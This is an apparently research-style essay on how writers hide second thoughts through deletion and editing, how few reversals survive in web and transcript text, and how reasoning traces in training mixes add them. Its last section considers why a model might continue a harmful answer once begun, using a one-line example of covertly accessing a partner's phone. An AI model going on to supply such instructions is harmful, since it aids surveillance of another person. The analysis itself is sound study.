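The categories overlap because annotators marked every category that might apply when they were unsure. Half of the changes in meaning added or removed supporting information, such as an example. Revisions that toned down a statement, as Karen did by adding "I didn't think anyway", made up 0.8 per cent.

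About two thirds of revisions affected less than a word, another quarter affected a single word, and only 3.5 per cent involved a clause or anything longer. The average revision removed three or four characters. Students made 78 per cent of their revisions at the leading edge, which is the end of the text so far, rather than in earlier passages.

The revisions in the bottom row of the table come closest to abandoning an undertaking. The zero there is rounded, since the published spread implies that at least one student changed a subtopic, but such revisions were still rarer than the changes of message in Levelt's experiment, which made up about 1 per cent of repairs. The comparison is loose because the annotators here were looking for a more drastic kind of change.

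These figures have two limitations. Annotators agreed only moderately on whether a revision changed the meaning (0.59) and poorly on what kind of change it was (0.22), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The students, like Levelt's speakers, also had their aim set for them, and they wrote something short in one sitting. Someone who spends a year on a book has far more opportunity to discover that a chapter doesn't work.

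Other research does little to fill the gap. *Zooming in on the process-product nexus of meaning-related revisions*, a close study of twelve adolescent writers, notes relatively little previous work on revisions that change a text's meaning.

### False starts inside a sentence

A comparison by Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, helps to separate typing slips from second thoughts. Deane, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, recorded eighth-grade students at one school as they retyped an article about *Huckleberry Finn*, drafted an essay on whether schools should be allowed to sell junk food, and later edited their drafts. The team recruited 463 students and got usable logs from 371. Not every student had a usable log for every task, so there were 341 logs of retyping, 294 of drafting and 168 of editing.

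Retyping is a useful baseline because people copying an article can hit the wrong key but have no ideas of their own to reconsider. Backspaces made up 9 per cent of students' actions while retyping, and 18 per cent when students at the same school drafted essays.

Students also deleted more at a time when drafting than when retyping. For the median student, deletions of more than one word had a share of 17.1 per cent in drafting and 3.5 per cent in retyping. The retyping figures must contain a misprint, because the published upper quartile is lower than the median, but the test comparing the two tasks found a clear difference. When students moved back to change something in a draft, they typically went back 26 characters, so they were often still in the same sentence. Deane and colleagues attribute the backspacing in drafting to false starts and to revisions within the sentence.

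A student who types "Schools should not sell", deletes the last three words and writes "let students choose" has removed the false start before finishing the sentence, so it would not appear in any draft that a teacher or a friend might read. We can't tell from the study how often the students dropped the point and not just the phrasing, since both would leave a run of backspaces. Some of the extra backspacing may also be corrections of ordinary typing slips, because students typed slightly faster when they were drafting.

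The median share of multiword deletions fell to zero when students edited their essays. The definition of editing limits what this shows, because the researchers counted a session as editing only if the student seemed to be working on language and errors and not on content. *Phase to Phase* (Conijn, Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) reviews other research in which writers introduced and revised new ideas less often as they approached a final version. It also describes an earlier study that found a final revision phase in only 65 per cent of writing sessions. In the other sessions, writers apparently did any revising while they were drafting.

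The median student in the ETS study spent 73 per cent of drafting time in pauses of more than two seconds, compared with 45 per cent of retyping time. The student must have spent some of those drafting pauses thinking of sentences and rejecting them. Planning may therefore reduce the number of false starts on the screen partly by moving them into the writer's head, where no log can record them.

### Ong and Medawar on what readers miss

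According to Bowen's *Unfolding Choices in Digital Writing*, linguists often treat a text as though its author wrote it in one go, when it may have taken weeks or years. In that time, a writer can discard far more than a phrase.

In *Orality and Literacy*, Walter Ong contrasted spoken corrections, which add to an error, with written ones, which can remove it. This was part of his larger argument that writing changes how people think because it lets them go back over their words, remove inconsistencies and choose again. Writers lose no credibility by making these changes, because readers don't know about them. Ong also thought that print makes a text seem finished and closed. Handwritten manuscripts stayed closer to the give and take of conversation, since readers added comments in the margins.

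The keystroke studies support Ong on the main point. In the log about novels and poems, the inconsistency between "every day" and "Somedays I do not write" disappears as he would expect. But Ong was explaining why readers can't see corrections, not how serious the corrections are. In the student texts, most deletions removed a few mistyped letters. Erasing those makes a text look more fluent than the typing was, but it doesn't make the writer look more certain.

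In *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, a 1963 radio talk, the immunologist Peter Medawar argued that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking behind them. He was criticizing the standard order of a paper, not accusing scientists of inventing results. A paper describes the methods, then the results, and only then discusses what they might mean, which makes it look as if the scientist collected facts with an open mind until a conclusion emerged. Medawar thought that scientists really begin with a guess, which determines what observations they make. He wanted papers to put the discussion first, and scientists to admit that their ideas often come to them in ways they can't explain.

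If Medawar is right, a scientist can hide a change of mind without deleting a word. Suppose a researcher spends a year on one explanation, finds that it fails, and starts writing only after a second one has worked. A keystroke log of the paper might contain only typing slips. The abandoned explanation was never in the draft, because scientists by convention report what they now believe. Ong's point about erasing applies only to what someone has already written down, so it doesn't cover cases like this.

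Both arguments have many exceptions. Some drafts survive, and a few become famous. In 1971 Valerie Eliot published the drafts of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, including long passages he had cut, many on Ezra Pound's advice. Scientists keep notebooks, which historians read. Journals print errata, which are visible repairs.

Errata, drafts and notebooks are less like spoken corrections than they seem. An erratum usually appears after the article and in a different place, and it gives the right figure without showing how anyone came to doubt the wrong one. It also covers only errors that the author and everyone else who checked the article missed. Drafts and notebooks show more of the thinking, but people tend to preserve and publish them after the finished work has become important.

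Some writers also describe their failures in the finished work. In *Astronomia Nova* (1609), Johannes Kepler takes the reader through several unsuccessful attempts to work out the orbit of Mars before he arrives at an ellipse. This is a counterexample to Medawar, since a reader can follow Kepler as he adopts a theory and then abandons it. However, the historian James Voelkel has argued that Kepler arranged the story carefully to persuade astronomers who were likely to resist his conclusions. Kepler also knew which attempts would fail by the time he wrote them up. His book therefore shows how he explained his mistakes afterwards, which may differ from what he did when he noticed them.

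### Three kinds of loss

Readers may never see the phrases and arguments that a writer deletes, or the whole texts that a writer leaves unpublished. Researchers have measured some of these much more than others.

Researchers have measured deleted phrases well. Several studies with different writers and tasks agree that people delete a noticeable share of what they type, usually within moments of typing it. Most of these deletions would count as wording repairs or something more trivial. Editing therefore removes many small corrections that a listener would have heard in speech, but only a small proportion of them would have taught a learner anything about changing course.

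None of these studies properly measured deleted arguments. Tian's method tends to leave them out, and the 65 students wrote texts too short to contain many. But the recordings needed to study them may already exist. A researcher could search the KLiCKe logs for every deletion longer than a sentence, read what the writer had removed, and judge whether the point still appears elsewhere in the essay. Conijn and colleagues also mention a project that followed the writing of an entire novel over 386 sessions. Its researchers grouped the sessions by how much the writer jumped around in the text, and they could presumably also have looked for scenes that the novelist wrote and then dropped.

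Texts that never reach a reader are the hardest to count. They include the angry letter left in a drawer and the article abandoned when its author sees, two thirds of the way through, that the idea is wrong. Even the keystroke studies leave them out. About 10,000 people attempted the KLiCKe tasks and not all of them finished, but the corpus contains only completed essays, so anyone who gave up partway is missing from it.

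The nearest thing to a measurement of abandoned writing comes from medicine, where researchers compare clinical trial registers with journals and find that many trials are never published. But those figures count unreported studies, not abandoned writing. A trial can go unpublished because the result was dull or the funding ran out, without anyone having changed their mind.

Abandoning a text also removes more than editing it does. When the friend with the burnt pan gets an email containing only "Soak it overnight", the bad suggestion is gone but the good advice remains. If the sender had decided not to give advice and deleted the email, there would be nothing to learn from. People who conclude that they should not be writing something have good reason to delete it, so the changes of mind closest to a refusal are probably also the least likely to leave any text behind.

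## Do people reverse themselves in view when they type to each other?

Comparing telephone calls with essays can't show why essays contain so few visible reversals, because essay writers can delete but also write more formally, plan for longer, and have nobody responding as they go. Instant messaging helps separate some of these possible causes. Friends who chat by text write about as casually as they talk and may answer each other within seconds, but they can still delete anything they haven't sent. If their changes of mind stay in view, essays probably have few because they are formal or written without a partner. Being able to delete must explain a good deal of the difference if the changes disappear from chat too.

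### What friends delete before sending

The best evidence comes from screen recordings. In *Repair: Comparing Facebook 'Chat' with Spoken Interaction*, Meredith and Stokoe (2014) analysed 75 one-to-one Facebook conversations. Four people recorded their own screens while chatting with 33 others. The recordings show everything these four typed and deleted, but while the other person was typing, they show only an icon indicating this. Meredith and Stokoe could therefore compare the repairs that both people saw with those that only the writer saw.

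In one conversation, Joe tells Isla about a woman he met while drunk the night before. Isla starts to reply by asking where he was, and adds that she bets he can't remember a thing. She then deletes this and sends "oh dar", which she corrects to "oh dear". Joe sees her correct the spelling, but not that she dropped the question and the joke. In her doctoral thesis, *Chatting Online*, Meredith (2014) points out that the question would have invited Joe to go on with his story, whereas "oh dear" doesn't. We can't tell from the recording why Isla decided against asking.

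In another example, Isla and Guy are going to share a house with other people, and nobody has agreed to take the small bedroom. Isla starts to type that "becca and I are" going to have to do something, deletes those words, and writes that "two of us" will have to do half a year each. Meredith treats this as withdrawing an offer before Guy could see it. On the telephone, Guy would have heard her start to volunteer.

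Many hidden repairs matter less than these. Isla also corrects the spelling of "knackered" and replaces a smiling face with a winking one. Meredith and Stokoe examined individual cases, so we can't tell what share of the hidden repairs were changes of course.

The other person's messages can also prompt a deletion. While Rob is telling Katie how a travel agent ruined some friends' flight, she types "what tell me". Before she can send it, Rob's next messages arrive with the story, so she deletes her request and sends a swear word in sympathy.

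Smith and Sauro (2009), in *Interruptions in chat*, studied 23 American students of German who chatted in pairs to work out the order of some film stills. A partner's message arrived 147 times while a student was typing, and 44 of those times (30 per cent) the student then deleted something from the line they were typing. The odds of a deletion fell by about 4 per cent with each keystroke the student had already typed, so 20 more keystrokes reduced them by more than half. Smith and Sauro suggest that discarding a longer message wastes more effort, especially in a foreign language. Some of the 44 deletions might have happened anyway, since students also deleted text when no message had arrived.

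In Meredith's collection, only one writer mentions a hidden repair to the other person. While planning to watch a film with Guy, Isla types "bring one", deletes it, and then sends "i was gonna say bring one". She teases him that he can't, because he downloads his films illegally. Even then, Guy cannot tell whether she had really typed the request.

Meredith notes that some earlier researchers suggested that self-repair doesn't occur in online chat. Most of them had worked from logs of sent messages. Although they were experts looking for repairs, they drew the wrong conclusion from these logs.

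Meredith and Stokoe concluded that online chat is an adaptation of spoken conversation, and that it is too early to assume the two are very different. Chatters repair the same sorts of things as speakers, such as what they are asking for, whom they mean and how seriously they should be taken, but they can do it before anyone else sees. The chats they studied were casual and between people who knew each other well, so formality can't explain why the repairs are hidden.

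### What stays in view

Once the writers in these chats have sent a message, any correction they make to it is visible, as it is in speech. Callum congratulates a friend on "a ew pb" (a personal best in athletics) and then sends "new". Isla leaves the last character off an emoticon and then sends that character separately.

Meredith found that visible repairs mostly corrected slips like these. Repairs that changed what the writer was doing, such as replacing a request with a question, did not seem to occur in view. She suggests this may be because the writer can't delete a sent message and would have to send another one to change its purpose. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since speakers can't delete their words either, and they still say "no, wait". Chatters have probably made most larger changes before sending, whereas a missing letter is easy to overlook until the message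 appears in the conversation.

Some visible repairs clear up misunderstandings. Isla tells Dave that there is a letter for him at the students' union. He hopes it will be interesting, and she doubts it. Dave replies, "i cant see it lol". She thinks he means that he can't find the letter, so he explains that he can't see it being interesting, which clarifies his opinion without changing it.

Chat may also put less pressure on people to back down. In speech, Karen softened her complaint about a television programme when Ben didn't agree. In one of the Facebook chats, Isla complains to Callum that they never met over the holidays, though they could have. He doesn't reply for more than five minutes, and she then changes the subject without softening her complaint. One example can't establish a pattern, but a gap in chat is a weaker sign of disagreement than a silence on the telephone, because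 the other person may be talking to someone else or may have left the room.

The asterisk is the most recognisable mark of visible repair in typed conversation. *\*-repair in Online Discourse* (Collister, 2010) draws on more than 500,000 lines of chat recorded over three years among players of the online game *World of Warcraft*. One player sent "when i run ot" and, two seconds later, "out\*". Another corrected "throw" to "threw". A third, who was trying to buy gloves, left out the price, then repeated the request with the price and an asterisk.

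Players normally used the asterisk to correct typing mistakes, and Collister found that it was unsuited to clearing up misunderstandings. A one-word correction such as "out" makes sense only if the reader can still see the mistake on the screen. Players also used the asterisk to correct each other, often as a tease. After one player had advertised for nearly an hour that he had "GOT A HOLE BUNCH" of recruits, another replied with an asterisk and "whole".

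Collister studied repairs marked with an asterisk, so her examples would not include a player who wrote "actually, forget it, let's not attack". Her study shows what people use these repairs for, but not how often they change their minds in chat. Meredith's evidence is better on that point because she looked for repairs of every kind, though in a much smaller collection.

People also leave many slips uncorrected. Katie sends the word "accomadation", remarks "thats really not how its spelt", and doesn't correct it. A student project published by the University of Colorado (2020) lists "no correction" among the ways people respond to mistakes in text messages. Many messaging services now let people edit or delete a message after sending it, so fewer slips need to stay visible.

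### Showing people each other's deletions

If most repairs in chat are hidden, the other person may be missing something useful. Mills and Redeker (2023) tested this in *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination* by letting people see some of what their partners had deleted.

Pairs of Dutch-speaking students sat in separate rooms and tried to get through mazes on their screens while chatting by text. Gates blocked each player's way to the goal. To open them, the player had to direct their partner onto a switch that only the player could see, so the two had to keep describing positions to each other. Each pair attempted 12 mazes and had up to five minutes for each.

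The chat program sent every keystroke to a server. For 33 of the pairs, the server put back words that a player had deleted before sending a message, then added an editing term such as "uh" or "I mean" and the revised wording. If a player typed "On the top square" and changed "square" to "row", their partner received "On the top square umm I meant row." The sender saw only the message they had meant to send. The server altered messages from both players, but waited at least five turns before altering another one from the same person. Another 24 pairs received each other's messages unaltered.

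Players of this game usually begin by naming landmarks, such as "the sticking out part". Some later switch to coordinates, such as "row 3 column 2". Coordinates are shorter, but they work only if both players count from the same corner and agree whether to count missing squares. Earlier experiments had suggested that people develop coordinate systems partly by dealing with misunderstandings. Mills and Redeker therefore expected the pairs who saw repairs to use more coordinates. They also measured how many mazes the pairs solved, how much they wrote, how often they deleted text and how closely their descriptions matched.

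| Estimate from the experiment | Deletions hidden | Some deletions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a coordinate description | 2% | 34% |
| Messages per pair, first six mazes | 81 | 98 |
| Messages per pair, last six mazes | 48.5 | 58.5 |
| Different words per player, first six mazes | 119 | 135 |
| Different words per player, last six mazes | 67 | 77 |

The pairs who saw repairs used more coordinates, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The plausible range was 0 to 18 per cent for the pairs with hidden deletions and 7 to 77 per cent for the pairs who saw repairs. Seeing repairs also made the pairs worse at the game. They sent about a fifth more messages, and their odds of solving a maze were about 60 per cent lower. This surprised Mills and Redeker, because in earlier studies the pairs who used more abstract descriptions had generally done better.

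Seeing repairs did not clearly change the length of players' messages, how closely their descriptions matched, how soon they first used coordinates, or how often they deleted text. Players deleted something in 39 per cent of messages during the first six mazes and 34 per cent during the last six. The messages averaged only about 14 to 17 characters, so even very short messages often involve a repair that the finished text does not show.

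Some of the restored words would have been useful to a partner. One player's message became "then go four or uh three down", which suggests trouble with counting the squares. Another player began counting from top to bottom, then switched to bottom to top. The sent versions give a single clear instruction and leave out the other way of counting that the writer had considered. A partner who sees both versions could notice that the two of them have been counting differently and settle on one system.

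Mills and Redeker offer this as one of several explanations. The added "uh" might have made readers pay more attention to the words after it, or prompted them to think of less familiar descriptions. It might also have made the sender seem unsure, so readers took more care. The experiment can't separate these effects because the server always added an editing term along with the deleted words.

The server also restored deletions regardless of content, and many were typing mistakes. One player's message about a row of seven spaces reached the partner as the equivalent of "7 bspac or uhm spaces". Garbled messages like this could explain why pairs failed to solve some of the mazes. People who correct themselves aloud also know that the listener can hear, and sometimes do it for a purpose, such as softening a refusal. The players had not meant their partners to see the deleted text, so the partners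 may have looked for a meaning that wasn't there. Mills and Redeker suggest exposing only one kind of repair at a time, such as changed descriptions without the typing slips.

Hiding a repair can therefore remove evidence of how the writer reached the final version, including what they considered and rejected. But the experiment does not suggest that restoring every deletion would improve the record, since much of the restored text was noise. It is also weak evidence about people who abandon what they are doing, because the players were guiding each other through a harmless maze and had no reason to stop halfway.

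### Posts that nobody sent

People who choose what to write have more reasons to give up on it. Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, measured how often this happened among 3.9 million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain over 17 days in July 2012. Facebook's web page recorded when somebody typed at least five characters into the box for a new post or a comment, but not what they typed. If the person did not share anything from that box within ten minutes, Das and Kramer counted the text as self-censored.

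By this measure, 71 per cent of users held something back at least once. They left 33 per cent of posts and 13 per cent of comments unsent. The unsent share was highest for posts to groups, at 38 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for posts on a friend's page.

Das and Kramer warn that false positives probably inflate these numbers. Someone who left to make tea and posted fifteen minutes later would count as having censored themselves, at least for a while. The measure would presumably also miss a person who deleted a rude comment and posted a polite one in its place. Without the text, we can't tell whether people regretted what they had typed or just lost interest.

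A diary study that Das and Kramer describe suggests some of the reasons. In it, 18 Facebook users reported things they had thought about posting but didn't. They wanted to avoid starting or continuing an argument, offending people, boring them, or giving the wrong impression of themselves. Sometimes posting was too inconvenient, for instance on a phone. All but the last are reasons for deciding that something should not be said. However, the users may never have typed some of the things they thought about posting.

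An unsent post is a different unit from a repair, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the very low rates among Levelt's speakers and the students Conijn and colleagues recorded, who were all doing set tasks. But even if nine in ten of the unsent posts were false positives, people would still have abandoned about 3 per cent of the posts they started.

Comments are more like conversation than posts are, because they answer somebody, and people abandoned them much less often. Das and Kramer suggest that a post takes more effort and has a vaguer audience, so its writer has more to worry about. If so, people may be less likely to abandon a message to one friend than a post that all their friends can read. The study didn't track private messages, so it doesn't show how often someone in a conversation like Isla and Joe's types a reply and then sends nothing.

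## Which written texts keep their reversals, and how common are they in training data?

Writers delete many of their second thoughts, but some kinds of writing keep reversals, and others include them on purpose. Even if reversals are rare, a large training set can contain many of them. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding phrases from a model's answers in its training text, reports that one open model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents. If only one in 10,000 had a clear reversal, that would still be more than 300,000 documents.

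### Real and staged changes of course

Some writers correct themselves for effect, which rhetoricians call epanorthosis. In the stock example, "Thousands, no, millions!", the writer had millions in mind from the start and kept the smaller number to make the larger one more impressive. A language model receives the same sequence of words whether or not the writer ever believed the first version. But the second claim in this example is stronger than the first, so a model trained on many like it would learn to predict an escalation after "no" rather than a retreat.

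Novelists can show something much closer to an abandoned action. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck writes to Miss Watson to tell her where she can find Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He then thinks about his friendship with Jim and tears the letter up. The reader still sees the whole letter, whereas nobody could have learned anything from a real letter that a real boy had torn up. Huck's change of mind was part of the scene Twain meant to write.

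Forum users sometimes change their minds in public. Someone who has recommended steel wool for a non-stick pan may come back an hour later and add, "EDIT: don't do this, it ruins the coating." By convention the original advice stays, though many forums would let the writer overwrite it without telling anyone. Many edit notes only fix a typo or thank people for replying. Some writers put the note at the top of the post, so readers see the correction before the mistake.

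More often, somebody else objects. One person recommends steel wool, and the next replies that it will strip the pan. The page then contains bad advice followed by a warning, but neither writer has reversed their own position. This exchange resembles the conversations in which a listener's doubts prompted the speaker to back down, except that the first person may never return to the thread.

Errata record real corrections, but if an article and its erratum are separate web pages, a training collection may contain only one of them or both as unrelated documents.

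Programmers keep unusually full records of their changes. Version-control software stores each version of a program they choose to save, with a note about what changed, and has a command for undoing earlier changes. These histories contain many real changes of direction, including approaches that someone tried for a month and dropped. But programmers, like essayists, can write and delete text between saves without leaving a record, and the code collections used to train models usually contain finished files without their histories.

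Worked solutions in mathematics can also include a failed attempt. A student asking for help online may show an approach that really did go wrong. A teacher who already knows the outcome may begin with an approach that looks promising, show why it fails and then give one that works. Both keep the failed attempt in the text and explain why to abandon it, so mathematical text is a good place to look for reversals.

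### What transcribers remove

Transcripts ought to be a rich source of reversals, since speakers can't delete what they have said. Transcribers can, however, and often do.

UK Parliament describes Hansard, its official record, as "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. The linguist Marc Alexander, who has watched the reporters at work several times, explains in *Speech in the British Hansard* (2023) that they sit in the chamber for five or ten minutes at a time and then write up what they heard with the help of a recording. They remove hesitations, stutters, false starts, slips and fillers such as "I mean", along with many uses of "actually" and "I think" that add nothing to the meaning.

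If the woman who said "his own paintings" and then "I mean his own frames" had been speaking in Parliament, Hansard would probably have printed only "his own frames".

Mollin's *The Hansard hazard* (2007) and an earlier study by Slembrouck compared the printed British Hansard with recordings. According to Alexander's summary, they found that the printed record left out features of speech including repetitions, hesitations, contractions and often intensifying adverbs. Editors do this in Canada too. The president of the Hansard Association of Canada told Maclean's that a member might say "to" several times before settling on another preposition, and that an editor might treat these as false starts.

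Corrections of fact have caused more trouble. In 1929 Hugh O'Neill MP complained that a minister had changed the record from what he said to what he ought to have said. Another member, who had asked follow-up questions based on the minister's original figures, objected that the questions now looked ridiculous. The Speaker ruled that members could correct errors in their speeches. Hansard now lists later corrections of fact on a separate page, like an erratum.

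The record can also lose remarks that somebody decides should not have been made. In January 2008, the Speaker decided to remove two "sedentary remarks" (comments that members call out from their seats) from the permanent record. Feldman (2025) quotes the announcement in *Unfit for Hansard?*.

Hansard probably preserves the more serious reversals. Its terms of reference, which date from 1893, forbid reporters to leave out anything that "adds to the meaning of the speech or illustrates the argument". A minister's announced change of mind should therefore appear in print. The reporters mainly remove repairs of wording and slips of the tongue, which are not good evidence that a speaker changed course. But none of this work measures how many corrected claims the reporters keep.

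Speech-recognition programs can have a similar effect. OpenAI released Whisper, a widely used one, in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts of varying quality. *Automatic Disfluency Detection from Untranscribed Speech* (2023) tested a small version on American telephone conversations and found that it tended to write what people had intended to say, without the disfluencies. Whisper can mark a disfluency with an asterisk, but in this test it marked only about a fifth of the disfluent speech.

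*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that Whisper has no setting for keeping words like "um". A suitable prompt makes it more likely to include them, but often also makes it add words that nobody said. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that transcribes repetitions, false starts and partial words.

*Reverb* (2024), from the transcription company Rev, shows one remark at three levels of detail. The fullest version begins "and and if you if you try and understand". The middle version drops the repeated "and", and the tidiest also drops the repeated "if you". Rev says readers prefer the middle version for captions. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it is easy to believe because captions have limited space and the repeated "and" adds no meaning.

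These tests mostly concern fillers and repetitions. A program that drops "uh" might still write "soak it for an hour, no, overnight" in full, because the correction changes the meaning. So transcripts may keep a larger proportion of reversals than of disfluencies in general, but we would need to compare recordings with transcripts to check.

### How much of the web comes in these forms

Most training text comes from the web, so we need to know how much of the web consists of transcripts, forums and fiction. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 formats. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after duplicates and obvious junk were removed. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and the team trained a much smaller model to imitate its labels. The two models agreed on about 92 per cent of the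 pages for which the large one was confident of the format.

Wettig and colleagues also worked out what happens to these formats when developers keep only the pages that score best on a quality filter. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM filter scores them by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Format | Whole collection | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
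|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| These four together | 13.5% | 8.6% | 25.5% |

The four formats most likely to contain visible reversals make up about an eighth of the collection. One filter reduces their share by a third and the other nearly doubles it, though neither was designed with reversals in mind. Two developers who start from the same web pages can therefore end up with a threefold difference in the share of these formats.

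Transcripts account for 2.5 per cent, or about five billion tokens, but unedited talk makes up much less than that. The category includes films, which have scripts, newspaper interviews, which journalists tidy up, and speeches and lectures, which speakers may have prepared. Transcripts like those of Shriberg's telephone calls, which record every "uh" and false start, must be a small part of it.

The figures for forums may be too low because each page gets only one label, so a news article with two hundred comments may count as news. But most comments contain no reversal, so none of these shares is an estimate of how common reversals are.

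Developers can also choose the proportions directly. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures to predict which mixture would give the best results on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense. In the predicted mixture, transcripts fell to 0.1 per cent, while tutorials, in which writers typically explain a task without reversing themselves, rose from 3.6 to 20.3 per cent.

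### Counts of backtracking

The only direct count of reversals in pretraining text seems to come from mathematics. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied why some models improve much more than others during training to solve puzzles by trial and error. They suspected that the better learners already had useful habits, including backtracking, which they define as explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error, as in "This approach won't work because..."

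To measure how often such habits appear in training data, the team took 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. They gave a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, examples of the behaviour and asked it to count the separate occurrences in each document. They did the same for three other behaviours: checking a result, dividing a problem into smaller ones, and working backwards from the goal.

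Gandhi and colleagues plot the average number of times backtracking and checking occur per document, and describe both as infrequent, even in text about mathematics. The result supports the idea that written text seldom shows people abandoning an approach. But it depends on how well one model recognised backtracking, and the definition doesn't distinguish a writer who got stuck from a teacher who included a mistake on purpose. It also covers a kind of writing in which people have good reason to publish only the solution that worked.

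The team then tested whether more backtracking would help. They selected documents that contained the four behaviours, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued pretraining a small Llama model on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After the same puzzle training, this model did about as well as a Qwen model that had previously been far ahead. A Llama model given similar documents with few of the behaviours improved much less. The experiment shows that a modest amount of such text can help, but because the rewriting instructions for the first set explicitly asked for the behaviours, it doesn't show that the original web pages would have been enough.

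Nobody appears to have published a similar count for general web text, but existing methods for counting reversals in model-written text could be adapted. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts matches per 1,000 tokens for a fixed list of phrases, including "hold on", "scratch that", "on second thought" and "actually". The paper describes this as a surface measure that nobody has yet checked against human judgements.

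*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) did check its list, which includes "wait", "mistake" and "error". In a sample of 100 matches from models' mathematical work, 94 were corrections or recalculations. The list would be far less accurate on ordinary web pages, where these words have many other uses, as in "wait for a bus" or "error message". The check also didn't measure how many corrections the list missed, and Levelt's speakers often corrected themselves without any such word.

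A better count would combine a phrase search with reading. It could go roughly like this:

1. Draw random pages from each of the 24 web formats, so that forums can be compared with tutorials.
2. Search them for correction markers, and also take a random sample of passages without any, to estimate how many reversals the search misses.
3. Have people read both sets and decide whether the writer changed a word, corrected a claim or abandoned an action. A language model could do the rest of the reading if it agreed well with them.
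4. Record whether the same person wrote both the mistake and the correction, which comes first on the page, and whether the writer seems to have planned it.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) has a useful rule for the third step. It asks a language model to find backtracking in another model's reasoning, and to count an expression of concern only if an attempt to check or correct something follows. Under this rule, a forum user who writes "wait, is this safe?" and keeps scrubbing without checking has not reversed.

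The sample would have to be large. If people abandon an action in one document out of 10,000, a sample of 200,000 documents would contain about 20 cases. That would be enough for a rough overall rate, but it averages fewer than one case per format, which is too few to show which formats have the most. For distinctive phrases such as "scratch that", people could search a whole training collection of 4.6 trillion tokens with an index like the one behind *OLMoTrace*, then read a sample of the matches.

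### Reasoning written by models

Since 2025, more and more training text has come from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers save these reasoning traces, including failed attempts, and train other models on them. They used to do this mainly in post-training, but *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards using them earlier in training.

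The traces often enter during midtraining, a short stage near the end of pretraining that uses carefully selected text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the composition of its training data. In January 2025, its paper *2 OLMo 2 Furious* described a midtraining mix that was about half filtered web pages, with other text from sources such as Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. By December, *Olmo 3* described a mix that included "thinking traces" to prepare the model for post-training.

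Nine of the sources in the newer mix consist of such thinking. Together they contain about 8.3 per cent of the mix's 100 billion tokens, but only about 1.4 per cent of its documents, because the traces are long. The first stage of pretraining had a budget of about six trillion tokens, so the traces make up about 0.14 per cent of the two stages combined. Which figure matters most depends on how much the late stages affect the model, and *Alignment Pretraining* gave some reason to think that a little text near the end can have a large effect.

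Other developers have used similar or larger shares:

| Model | Midtraining text | Reasoning material |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (December 2025) | about 100 billion tokens | 8.3% |
| Laguna (May 2026) | about 60 billion tokens | about 40% |
| Instella-MoE (September 2026) | about 100 billion tokens | the Olmo 3 mix, with more reasoning in one version |

The Laguna figure comes from the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) and covers logic and reasoning as a whole. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows how one published collection can end up in the training data of other models. Companies with the strongest models generally don't publish their training data mixes, so we can't tell whether these shares are typical.

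The shares also don't measure how many reversals the models were trained on, because a trace can go straight to the right answer. Huang and colleagues studied the best balance between reasoning and single facts using artificial problems, and every reasoning example was correct at every step. How often a model backtracks also depends heavily on the circumstances. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* reports a match rate of 3.8 per cent for a Qwen model in one condition and 46.7 per cent in another.

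Some of the reversals are also unnecessary. The instructions in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* include separate categories for trying to fix something that wasn't wrong and for changing strategy needlessly. A model trained on many such traces could learn that "wait" follows correct steps as well as mistakes.

Developers add reversals in one part of the mix but may be removing them in another. For part of the midtraining data for *Olmo 3*, one language model turned Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions, and another rewrote mathematical web pages. These rewritten texts made up about 13 per cent of the mix, more than the thinking traces did. A multiple-choice question has no obvious place for "EDIT: I was wrong", and a model asked to improve a solution might well leave out the failed attempt. Nobody seems to have compared the texts before and after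 rewriting to count the reversals lost.

The new reversals also tend to be switches to another method for the same problem, since several of the thinking sources in *Olmo 3* are specifically about maths or code. Laguna's developers put special markers around the reasoning to separate it from the answer in the training text. A trace with its answer is like a telephone call followed by an email. The trace includes the steel wool idea and its rejection, and the answer then starts with "Soak it overnight."

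## What would a model trained on edited text expect after a harmful answer has begun?

Suppose somebody on a forum asks how to read their girlfriend's messages without her knowing. A stranger types, "First, get hold of her phone while she's asleep," and then decides not to help. He deletes the sentence and posts "Talk to her instead", or closes the page without posting. A second stranger types the same sentence, continues, and posts a full set of instructions. If a language model later trains on the forum, its training data contains the harmful opening only in the second stranger's post, followed by the rest of the instructions.

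*Physics of Language Models* similarly conjectures that models don't correct a mathematical mistake immediately because their training text contains few examples of people doing so. A footnote explains that people who notice an error in an article simply delete the line. For harmful answers, the size of the effect depends on how many people change their minds and how many of them leave evidence of it in the text.

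### How deletion changes the frequencies

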